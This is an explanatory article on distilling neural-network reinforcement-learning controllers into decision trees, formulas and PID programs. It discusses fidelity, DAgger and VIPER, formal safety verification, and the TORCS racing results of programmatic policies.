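# Distilling reinforcement-learning controllers into forms that engineers can read

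## What it means to distil a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a numerical reward scoring each action. The result is usually a neural network, which turns measurements into an action through thousands of multiplications that nobody can follow. Distillation fits a second controller to the network's behaviour, in a simpler form that an engineer can read, such as a short decision tree or a formula.

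Engineers who run chemical reactors, wind farms and building heating might want to distil a learned controller. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) report in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* that operators rarely deploy such controllers, despite their good results, because they are black boxes.

### A tank and a valve

For example, a controller might have to hold the water level in a tank at 2.0 m, the setpoint. Water enters through a motorised valve and leaves at whatever rate the downstream process draws it. At normal demand, a valve opening of 50% holds the level there.

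The state is the information the controller has at a given moment, which here is the level and how fast it is rising or falling. A state can also include earlier measurements and actions, as Brandner and Lucia (2025) note in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. The action is the valve opening, from 0 to 100%. A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, written $a = \pi(s)$.

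After each action the controller receives a reward, a number calculated from a formula the designer picks. For the tank, the reward could be minus the squared distance from 2.0 m, less a small penalty for moving the valve, since movement wears it out. A poorly chosen formula can reward bad control. *From Data to Valves* (2026) gives its building controller no bonus for using less energy than the target, because with such a bonus it would earn reward for keeping the valve closed even as the building became very uncomfortable.

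The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Later rewards are often reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so an action that earns little reward now can still be right if it leads to enough reward an hour later.

The Q-function puts a figure on that. It is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

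$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a,\; a_t=\pi(s_t)\ \text{for}\ t\geq 1\right]$$

With the tank at 2.0 m and steady, opening the valve to 60% instead of 50% for one minute barely changes Q, because the policy puts the error right a minute later. With the tank at 0.2 m and falling fast, the same ten points may decide whether it runs dry. Q therefore shows where a mistake is expensive, which is why some distillation methods record it alongside the actions. (Control engineers tend to count costs where machine learning counts rewards. In Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, for instance, the best action is the one with the lowest Q.)

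### What plants already use

A real plant would almost certainly hold this level with a PID controller, whose action is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers had a PID structure. The figure is old, but Bloor and colleagues still describe PID as dominant in the regulatory layer.

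PID control is limited because it is linear, treats errors above and below the setpoint alike, and does not plan. If demand jumps every morning at six, a PID controller opens the valve only after the level drops. It also cannot account for a hard limit, such as a maximum reactor temperature, except indirectly through its tuning.

Model predictive control (MPC) deals with most of this. At every sampling instant, the controller uses a model of the plant to simulate some number of steps ahead from the measured state. It searches for the sequence of valve openings that minimises its objective function while staying within the limits, applies the first opening, and starts again. However, Brandner and Lucia point out that errors in the model can badly degrade performance, while a model detailed enough to avoid them can make the optimisation too slow to solve in real time.

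Reinforcement learning does the heavy computation before deployment. The simulator can be slow and awkward because only the finished policy has to run on the plant, and a network computes its action almost instantly. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC) and finds that their strengths are nearly opposite. MPC has a strong theory of stability and routinely handles constraints. Reinforcement learning works with almost any kind of state and simulator, but it has little stability theory, struggles to guarantee constraints, and performs poorly in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

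It is also not obvious that a simple loop needs a learned controller. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compares PID, MPC and a learned controller. Constrained MPC performed best, closely followed by a PID controller with three parameters, whereas the learned controller took several days to tune. Much current work therefore keeps the PID loop and adds learning around it. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses a learned agent to find good operating parameters, then passes them to an ordinary tuned PID controller. In other work, the learned policy drives the actuator. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) trained policies to hold the level of the lower of two stacked tanks by setting a pump's voltage, then tested them on the physical rig.

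Such a policy is hard to read mostly because of its size. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distils a network that balances a pole on a cart, a standard exercise. The network has four inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output, or about 67,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything alone. A textbook controller needs only four numbers for the same task. An engineer who finds a PID loop too aggressive can turn down a gain, but a network has no equivalent setting, as Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *TalkToAgent*.

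### The recipe

Distillation in its basic form takes three steps. Run the trained network on the plant or simulator. Record each state $s_i$ together with the action $a_i$ that the network took there. Then fit a readable policy to the recorded pairs, exactly as one would fit a curve to data. Where the action is a continuous quantity like a valve opening, Bruninx and colleagues choose the surrogate that minimises the mean squared difference

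$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(a_i-\hat a_i\right)^2$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the surrogate's action in state $s_i$ and $M$ is the number of pairs. The reward plays no part in this formula. The surrogate learns what the network does, with no information about why.

The name comes from *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015), which aimed for compression rather than readability. It distilled networks that play Atari games into surrogates that were also neural networks, up to 15 times smaller with no loss of score. Later work replaced the small network with a tree or a formula.

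Practitioners vary each step. A well-trained network keeps the tank near 2.0 m, so a plain recording contains almost no examples of what to do at 0.5 m. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore add random noise to the network's actions while they record, which pushes the system close to failure and captures the recoveries. Other methods correct for distribution shift, in which the surrogate's own errors lead it into states that the recording missed. Bruninx and colleagues alter the fit by giving more weight to moments when more money is at stake. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) adds a procedure after the fit that cuts the finished tree down step by step.

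### One controller in four forms

The examples below use invented numbers to show what an engineer would see after distilling the tank's network. They compare the forms at a single state, where the level is 1.8 m and falling by 0.05 m a minute.

A small decision tree asks one question at a time and ends in a fixed action:

```
if level is below 2.0 m:
    if falling faster than 0.02 m/min:   valve 65%
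    otherwise:                           valve 55%
otherwise:
    if rising faster than 0.02 m/min:    valve 35%
    otherwise:                           valve 45%
```

The tree opens the valve to 65% in the example state. It has no 50% setting, so at normal demand it can only stay near the setpoint by switching between 45% and 55%. Engineers call such rapid switching chattering.

An equation gives a smooth response and can bend. Write $e$ for the error, 2.0 m minus the level, and $v$ for the rate at which the level is rising:

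$$u = 50 + 40e + 200e^{3} - 60v$$

The cubic term makes the valve react more than proportionally when the level is far off. In the example state $u$ is 62.6%.

The linear feedback law $u=-Kx$ has no bend. Here $x$ lists how far each measured quantity is from where it should be, $u$ is the change from the normal 50% opening, and $K$ is a row of fixed gains. If $x$ consists of the level minus 2.0 m and the rate of rise, and $K=(40,\ 60)$, the example state gives $u=-(40\times(-0.2)+60\times(-0.05))=11$, so the valve goes to 61%. Hein and colleagues recall that if the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic and the action is unlimited, the best possible policy has exactly this form, and $K$ can be found by solving a matrix equation. Real valves stop at 0 and 100%, and real plants are not quite linear. Distillation instead gets $K$ by regression on the network's actions.

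A PID formula adds memory:

$$u = 50 + K_P\,e + K_I\sum e\,\Delta t + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term $K_P e$ responds to the current error. The integral term responds to accumulated error. Without it, if demand settled above normal, the level would settle somewhat below 2.0 m and stay there. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change and damps the motion. With $K_P=40$, $K_I=2$, $K_D=60$ and an accumulated error of 1.5 metre-minutes, the example state gives $50+8+3+3=64\%$.

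This formula is the earlier linear law, with the same gains, plus an integral term. It is still a linear law, but its state now includes the accumulated error. If the network being distilled acts only on the present level and its rate of change, the fit is unlikely to give $K_I$ much weight, and the engineer may receive a PID formula with its most useful term missing.

### Telling a good surrogate from a bad one

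Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's actions match the network's on a stated set of states. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as accuracy measured against the black box's output instead of the true values. For a valve, the usual measures are the mean squared error above and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's actions that the surrogate reproduces. Engineers can compute either measure from recorded pairs without running the plant.

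Closed-loop performance is how well the plant runs when a policy chooses the actions and those actions affect the states it receives next. Engineers measure it by letting the surrogate control the tank, or a simulation of it, and recording the return, the cost or the time spent out of limits.

Surrogates can match a network equally well and still perform differently in operation. Bruninx and colleagues fitted two surrogates of the same type to one network, one with plain squared error and one with errors weighted by the money at stake. Both had an $R^2$ of 0.57. In six months of simulated operation, the first left imbalance costs of €0.63 per megawatt per settlement period and the second €0.58. The gap is small, but the $R^2$ values did not reflect it at all. Rusu and colleagues had found a much larger gap on the game Breakout. A surrogate trained to match the network's Q-values by squared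 error reached 34% of the network's score, even though training had made that error small. The Q-values of two actions are often so close that a tiny error can reverse their order. A surrogate trained to match a sharpened ranking of the actions reached 95%.

Even controllers with the same return can behave differently. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as did the network. But the tree switched the direction of its force rapidly, while the network pushed smoothly. The reward was one point per step upright, so it did not penalise this switching, which would be a problem on a real valve.

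Readability needs its own measure, usually simulatability, which is whether a person can work out by hand what the policy will do in a given state. The term goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton separates the size of the whole model from the work needed for one decision. A tree of depth seven, the depth that Al-Tamari and Kadour used, takes at most seven comparisons to reach an action but can have 128 leaves, so one decision is easy to follow but the whole policy is hard to hold in mind. Lipton also denies that trees, rules or linear models are inherently readable, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact network. Researchers can test simulatability on people, though there is no standard protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn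 Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that gave respondents formulas with multiple-choice questions about the output and counted the correct answers.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

Engineers can use the surrogate in two ways. They can replace the network with it, so that the policy they read is the one controlling the valve. Or they can leave the network in control and use the surrogate to explain what the network does. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) takes the second approach, using surrogates such as linear policies to interpret an already trained network.

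The same tree carries different risks in the two roles. If it runs the plant, its differences from the network are harmless unless they make the plant run worse, and some may be improvements. But if it explains the network, every difference is a false statement about the controller in charge. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation worth keeping beside the original must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin was writing about courts and hospitals, where a model classifies cases. Disagreement about a valve's position comes in degrees, and the difference between 61% and 62% open misleads nobody. The argument matters when the surrogate would open the valve and the network would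 close it.

A readable controller can also be learned directly, without ever training an opaque network. Hein and colleagues search for short equations and fuzzy if-then rules that earn a high return. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy from the start and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. Of those 34, half use decision trees and only two use equations. At least a dozen of the 54 did not aim for readability, so the difference between the two counts overstates the lead of direct learning. An earlier survey, Puiutta and Veith (2020), *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods imitate and simplify a complex model.

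There are three views on what to do about an unreadable controller: replace it with a readable surrogate, keep the network and use the surrogate to explain it, or skip the network and learn a readable controller directly. Four questions divide them. The first is how much performance the plant loses without the network. The second is whether a surrogate's agreement with the network on recorded states predicts how the surrogate will behave in the loop. The third, which applies to all three views, is whether people can in fact read the result and predict what it will do. The fourth is whether operators do and should trust a surrogate that differs from the network when the network stays in charge.

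## The case for running a decision tree in place of the network

Once a decision tree is good enough, engineers can delete the network and let the tree control the plant. They can then read the controller itself, and whatever they prove about the tree also holds for the plant, at least as far as their model of the plant is accurate. Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong part of the time does not apply, because the tree is the controller and not an explanation of one.

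Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama made the case for decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), using a method called VIPER that later papers on tree policies still use for comparison. They cared more about proving properties of a policy than about making it readable. A tree with enough nodes can represent a complicated policy, yet each leaf assigns one action to a simple box of states, so standard solvers can check its properties. Proving the same properties of a network is slow and often infeasible.

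Why involve a network at all? Growing a tree by trial and error worked badly. On cart-pole, the pole-balancing exercise, an older tree-based method called fitted Q iteration had reached a return of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice episodes. Bastani and colleagues relied on earlier findings that networks beat simpler models because they are easier to train, and not because they can represent more. If that is right, a good tree exists and the network is a way of finding it. (Some later methods do train trees without a network.)

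### How small errors compound

A tree fitted only to a recording of the network's own runs runs into distribution shift. If the tree opens the tank's valve slightly too little, the level drifts into a range with almost no recorded examples. The tree's next action is then close to a guess, and may move the level even further from the recorded data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound on the damage. Suppose the surrogate $\hat\pi$ disagrees with its teacher $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, and no single step costs more than 1. Then the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

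$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the fact that a mistake can happen at any step, and the other from the fact that each mistake can spoil every later step. With 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the extra term is 400, which is more than the worst possible cost of 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also tight, because on some problems the surrogate does that badly.

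More recordings of the teacher do not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to imitate a human steering in a racing game, on a track floating in space. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and contained no examples of how to recover from the controller's mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no example to follow when it was right up against one, and it kept getting stuck there.

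Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The surrogate drives, and the teacher labels each state the surrogate reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. These pairs join the training data, the surrogate is refitted to all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger controller never fell off the track. The method needs a teacher that can label any state on demand. Labeling is tedious for a person but takes a network very little computation, so DAgger suits distillation well.

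The bound improves to $J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$, apart from a small constant, with $\varepsilon$ now measured on the states that the surrogate visits. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher recovers quickly, $u$ is small. With $u=3$, the extra cost in the example above is 6 instead of 400. But if one wrong action can drop the pole for good, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

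### How VIPER works

Basic DAgger counts every disagreement equally, and Bastani and colleagues prove that such a count can rank the worse of two policies higher. Their example amounts to a corridor with a door worth 30 points eight steps to the left of the start and a prize worth 29.5 points nine steps to the right. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the door, where it walks past and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees at every step until it reaches the prize, but earns 29.5 points. Counting disagreements still ranks the always-left policy far above the always-right one.

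VIPER therefore weights each state by how much is at stake there:

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the network keeps control. The second term is the expected return if the worst available action comes next and the network then resumes control. The weight is close to zero when the tank is steady at its setpoint and large when the tank is about to run dry.

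The algorithm repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds and finishes with a fifth:

1. Run the current tree for some episodes and record each state it visits, together with the action the network would take there. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network drives.
2. Add these pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, picking each pair with a probability proportional to $\tilde\ell(s)$.
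4. Fit a tree to that set with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses, node by node, the measurement and threshold that best separate the actions.
5. After the last round, compare all the trees on fresh data and keep the best.

Resampling in step 3 has the same effect, on average, as a weighted loss, and requires no change to CART. Computing the weights takes a Q-function, but some networks output only action probabilities. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. This fits the idea less well, because the probability a network assigns to an action doesn't always reflect how much worse the alternatives would be.

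The performance bound reads

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1)$$

with high probability. $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest weighted loss that any one policy of the permitted kind achieves on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and the last term hides a constant and some logarithms. The factor $u$ has gone. The price of a mistake now sits inside $\varepsilon_N$, where it counts only in the states that carry it, so a tree that is accurate in the critical states can afford to be sloppy elsewhere.

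Strictly, the theorem does not cover VIPER. It requires a convex loss, which trees do not have, and Bastani and colleagues call their tree-fitting step a heuristic. It also requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of the episode length, but they ran 80 rounds on their largest game. So the bound explains why the weighting is sensible, but the evidence that VIPER works has to come from experiments.

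### The results of 2018, and a better fit

On Atari Pong, the network played from screen images, and the tree used seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity. VIPER matched the network's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, a tree of three nodes, one test and two possible actions, earned the full return. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a return of 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

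A person can't hold 769 nodes in mind, let alone 9,757. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are quick to verify, and by that standard their Pong result was a success. The results are less useful to an engineer who also wants to read the controller. The encouraging case for readability is cart-pole, but a short textbook controller also handles that task.

VIPER's weight has a gap, too. It records how much a state matters but treats all wrong actions there alike. If the tank is at 0.2 m and the network opens the valve fully, a tree that opens it to 90% and a tree that shuts it incur the same penalty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, score each action separately by its advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is how much better or worse the action is than carrying on with the network. An identity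 from reinforcement-learning theory links the advantage to the return $\eta$ of the tree $\mathbb{T}$:

$$\eta(\mathbb{T})=\eta(\pi^*)+\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{T}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t A_{\pi^*}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Choosing splits that maximise the total advantage should therefore maximise the tree's return. However, the expectation is over states the tree visits, while Li and colleagues fit the tree to states the network visited. The two sets are close when the tree is large enough to copy the network well. For small trees, they add a penalty whenever the tree's action differs from the network's, which keeps the tree near the recorded states.

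Across six tree sizes on three classic control tasks, the method had the best return in 15 of the 18 cases. A win by any of its four variants counted, and the penalty was tuned on the return itself, so the real margin is probably smaller. Still, on cart-pole with seven nodes, the penalised version had a return of 194, compared with 168 for plain imitation and 181 for VIPER's weighting applied to a fixed recording. On acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, even trees trained only to imitate the network did better than it did, with returns between −94 and −82 compared with the network's −102.

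Results on Pong show how much the choice of data and loss matters. With trees limited to a size of 80, Li and colleagues' tree, fitted to a recording of the network's own play, scored 21. A tree fitted to the same kind of recording with VIPER's weighting scored −7.6, although it copied the network's actions about as faithfully. Standard VIPER, which gathers data from the tree's own play, performed about as well as Li and colleagues' tree, but it visited a noticeably different set of states from the network (a discrepancy of 0.34 on their measure, against 0.09 for their tree). That difference would matter a good deal for a tree meant to explain the network, but it hardly matters for one that runs the plant.

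### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Correctness means that the controlled system never enters a bad state. Bastani and colleagues could not prove this for Atari Pong because nobody had equations for the game's dynamics, so they wrote a toy version in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom edge. VIPER produced a 31-node tree for it. They then set out to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps. If this always holds, it applies again after each return, so the paddle never misses.

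The ball and the tree both follow piecewise-linear rules, so the claim can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The Z3 solver then searches for a starting state that violates the claim. If there is none, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many starting states.

Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss. Both the tree and the network had played 50 perfect games before that. Bastani and colleagues tried adding a node at the top of the tree that forces a safer action in that region and, separately, lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

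The network did not have this fault; distillation introduced it. Anyone who had replaced the network with the tree because the tree played 50 perfect games would have installed a controller with a new fault. However, Bastani and colleagues had no practical way to check the network for other faults, whereas they found the tree's fault in seconds and needed only one node to fix it. This supports running the tree, but only if somebody verifies it.

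Stability is a stricter requirement than the pole merely staying up, because a system that starts close enough to the target must settle there. The usual way to prove it is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling. Bastani and colleagues could not prove stability for their existing cart-pole tree because neither the tree nor its network was stable. The reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height, and both policies did so without ever coming to rest.

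"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" then replaces the network as teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes feedback gains from a model of the system. VIPER distilled the regulator into a three-node tree whose leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed actions. The paper proves that this tree brings the pole to rest from any state whose coordinates are all within 0.03 of the upright, motionless state. The proof took 3.9 seconds and uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. The paper points out that a stability proof needs a model anyway, so using a teacher that needs one adds no requirement. That is true, but reinforcement learning then plays no part in the result. The tree is distilled from a textbook controller, which an engineer with the same model could have run directly.

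The third property, robustness, is how far the measurements can shift before the action changes. Computing it for a tree takes one small optimisation per leaf. At each of five random states of Atari Pong, this took under three seconds. For a network trained on the same game, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth. Robustness in this sense is the easiest of the three properties to check on real equipment because it needs no model of the plant. It is also the weakest guarantee, since a tree's action can be robust and still be wrong.

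### Longer proofs since then

Bastani and colleagues also proved that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first 10 steps of a 200-step episode and with linearised dynamics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tackle these limits in *VESPA*. They start from the box of all permitted starting states and split it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree gives a single action within each piece. Then they apply the equations of motion to each piece, enclose the result in a slightly larger box, and repeat. If no box touches the unsafe region, the tree is safe for the number of steps computed. If one does, the tree may still be safe, because the boxes include some states that the system can't reach.

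None of 21 new cart-pole trees trained with VIPER was provably safe for 200 steps, and a search through 100 million starting states found actual failures in 20 of them. Three of the trees had near-perfect returns, and all three passed the old 10-step check. One of those three failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching the failure. Whether this matters depends on the plant. A machine that starts a million times a year would fail this way roughly once every eight years.

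VESPA also repairs trees. It traces each violation back a number of steps, to states where the tree might still avoid it, and starts half of the further training episodes there. After that training the tree no longer imitates any network, but this doesn't matter if the tree will run the plant. König and colleagues tested the repair on trees trained without a network, but it can be applied to any tree that tests one measurement at a time.

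On mountain car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car gets out within 200 steps from every starting position. The same loop without the traced-back states produced this proof in 46 runs, so a good part of the gain came from repeating the training and checking. The results were worse on cart-pole, where the average length of the proof rose from 64 steps to at least 93, the average return fell from 496 to 423, and most runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory.

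Better software will not remove all of the difficulty. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every tree-controlled system over unlimited time, even when the dynamics are very simple. Over a limited time, safety can be decided, but doing so can take an extreme amount of computation. They also point out that step-by-step proofs can miss violations, since a drone can be inside its safe corridor at every sampling instant and leave it in between. Their method covers the time between samples.

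Trees make verification harder in one way. A network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which Schilling and colleagues note helps the analysis, but a tree can jump to a very different action when the state crosses a threshold. Every such jump splits the set of states that the verifier has to follow. All of these safety proofs also apply to a model of the system, so if the equations for a reactor or a building are only roughly known, the proof is only as reliable as those equations.

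### Why the proof stays with the tree

A safety result verified for the tree may not hold for the network, even if the two nearly always agree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, assessed how much assurance that agreement gives. They distilled the networks of a simulated drone team into trees that chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Using a model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event from a description of the system, they found a 0.3% chance of a collision per episode, below their limit of 1%.

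To extend the result to the networks, they bound the networks' collision probability by the tree's probability plus the episode length times the rate of disagreement. This gives $0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2$, which is uninformative, as they acknowledge, because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee that the networks stay under the 1% limit, the policies could disagree in at most about 3 or 4 of every 100,000 decisions.

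Farooq and Iqbal fell back on simulating the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. That low rate is reassuring, and it fits their finding that only 7% of the disagreements arose when drones were close to colliding. But the simulation tested only the networks, so it would have given the same figure without the trees. The trees also do little to help engineers read the controllers, because they have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone.

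A proof does carry over when the tree and the original controller are the same function. Schilling and colleagues mention dtControl, a tool that turns a table of states and actions into an equivalent tree, so any guarantee for the table also holds for the tree. Its successor, *dtControl2+$\varepsilon$* (2026), gives up some optimality for explainability. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Chang, Dahlin and colleagues convert a common type of network into a tree that gives the same action in every state, then verify the tree and run the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole. However, each node of such a tree tests a weighted sum of all the measurements, with weights taken from the network, so the conversion speeds up verification without making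 the controller readable.

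## The case for running equations or PID programs in place of the network

The main reason to replace the network with an equation or a PID program instead of a tree is that they can move a valve smoothly. A valve can stop anywhere between 0 and 100% open, but a tree with fixed actions can set at most one position per leaf. It needs at least 50 leaves to stay within one percentage point of a control law that sweeps the whole range. The tank's linear law, $u=50+40e-60v$, covers that range smoothly with three numbers.

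Ordinary trees also test one measurement at a time, so they handle combinations of measurements badly. When Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled their pole-balancing network, they kept the tree shallow by giving it an extra input, the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. That sum is a PD controller, meaning a PID controller without the integral term, so their tree already relied partly on a formula.

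Engineers can also see from a formula how strongly the valve reacts to each measurement, and they can enter PID gains into the control blocks that most plants already have. The formula may also behave better than the network it copies. *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) warns that networks and other numerical approximators can cause chattering and steady-state errors because of the way they interpolate.

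### A language for controllers

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a short program that takes the history of sensor readings and outputs an action. The language has constants, variables, ordinary operators and two operations on histories. `peek` reads the value at one time step, and `fold` combines a run of values into one, for instance by adding them. This is enough to write a PID controller, because `peek` gives the present error, `fold` gives the accumulated error, and the difference between two `peek`s gives the rate of change.

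The language allows far too many programs to search through, so the designer also writes a sketch, a grammar that restricts the search to programs with a certain structure. Verma and colleagues tested the method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator with 29 sensors, where the controller sets the steering and the acceleration. Their sketch permits a PID controller, or if-then-else statements that switch between several PID controllers. The search has to find the gains, the sensors to use and the conditions for switching.

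Searching for the program with the highest reward directly is hard, because a small edit to a program can change the reward for a whole lap in erratic ways. The method, called neurally directed program search, therefore trains a network first and looks for a program $e$ whose actions are close to those of the network $e_N$:

$$d(e_N,e)=\sum_{h\in H}\lVert e(h)-e_N(h)\rVert$$

$H$ is a collection of sensor histories, which grows as the search goes on:

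1. Drive the network for a lap and record the histories and its actions.
2. Generate short programs that fit the sketch, leaving their numbers blank, and tune the numbers to match the network's actions. Race the closest ones and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Race the current program for a lap, work out what the network would have done at each point, and add these pairs to the collection.
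4. Generate variants of the program by replacing parts of it, tune their numbers, and keep the variant closest to the network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 comes from DAgger and corrects for distribution shift in the same way.

### The acceleration program

The search produced the program below for acceleration on the harder of two training tracks. The published version writes out both branches in full, but they differ only in the target, so the arithmetic can appear once:

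```
if −0.001 < position < 0.001:   target = 0.44
otherwise:                      target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − rpm)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target − rpm over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

The position is the car's distance from the middle of the track, on a scale from −1 to 1, and rpm is the engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program does not use the other 27 sensors. It amounts to cruise control with two settings, a faster one when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a slower one everywhere else.

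If the car is in the middle and the engine speed is steady at 0.42, the speed is 0.02 below its target of 0.44. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.079, the integral term adds 0.001, and the derivative term is zero, so the command is about 0.08. If the car is off the middle at the same steady speed, the target is 0.40 and the command is about −0.08. If the car is in the middle but the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the derivative term is −0.49 and the command drops to about −0.41, although the speed is still below its target. The derivative term therefore contributes most of the command whenever the speed is changing, and it keeps the car from surging.

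Verma and colleagues add up only the last five error readings. Under a steady error, this sum settles at five times the error, so it acts as a little extra proportional gain. Unlike a true integral term, it cannot remove a steady offset. That may not matter in a race, but it would in the tank.

The steering program is even simpler. On both tracks, the search returned a single PID formula with no conditions that steers the car toward the middle of the track.

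### The racing results

Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. The table gives average lap times in seconds, and "none" means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

| Controller | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.27 | 109.66 |
| Program, full method | 61.56 | 158.87 |
| Program, no if-statements allowed | 61.60 | 165.13 |
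| Program, searched without the network | 127.09 | none |
| Program, histories never updated | none | none |
| Program, no sketch | none | none |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, which is a large loss if speed matters. The last row shows how much the search depended on somebody knowing that switching between PID controllers was a good way to drive a car. Without that hint the search found nothing, but with the hint and no network it still found a slow program for the easier track.

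Switching made little difference on the easier track, where plain PID formulas were 0.04 seconds slower. Verma and colleagues did not race a hand-tuned PID controller, so it is unclear how much the network added to what an engineer could have quickly achieved without it.

The program steered far more smoothly than the network. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13, compared with the network's 0.60. It also coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors the program relies on failed half the time, it covered 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network covered 21 metres.

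The program finished all four tracks that neither controller had seen in training, while the network crashed on each of them after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. This result attracted the most attention, and many people took it as evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program could finish unseen tracks because it drove slowly. They trained new networks after halving the reward for speed. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Ten of those 13 finished one of its two unseen tracks, and 9 finished the other. Only 4 of the 15 networks trained on the harder track learned to complete it, but all 4 finished both of its unseen tracks. Those 4 averaged 144 seconds a lap on the harder training track, which was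 faster than the program.

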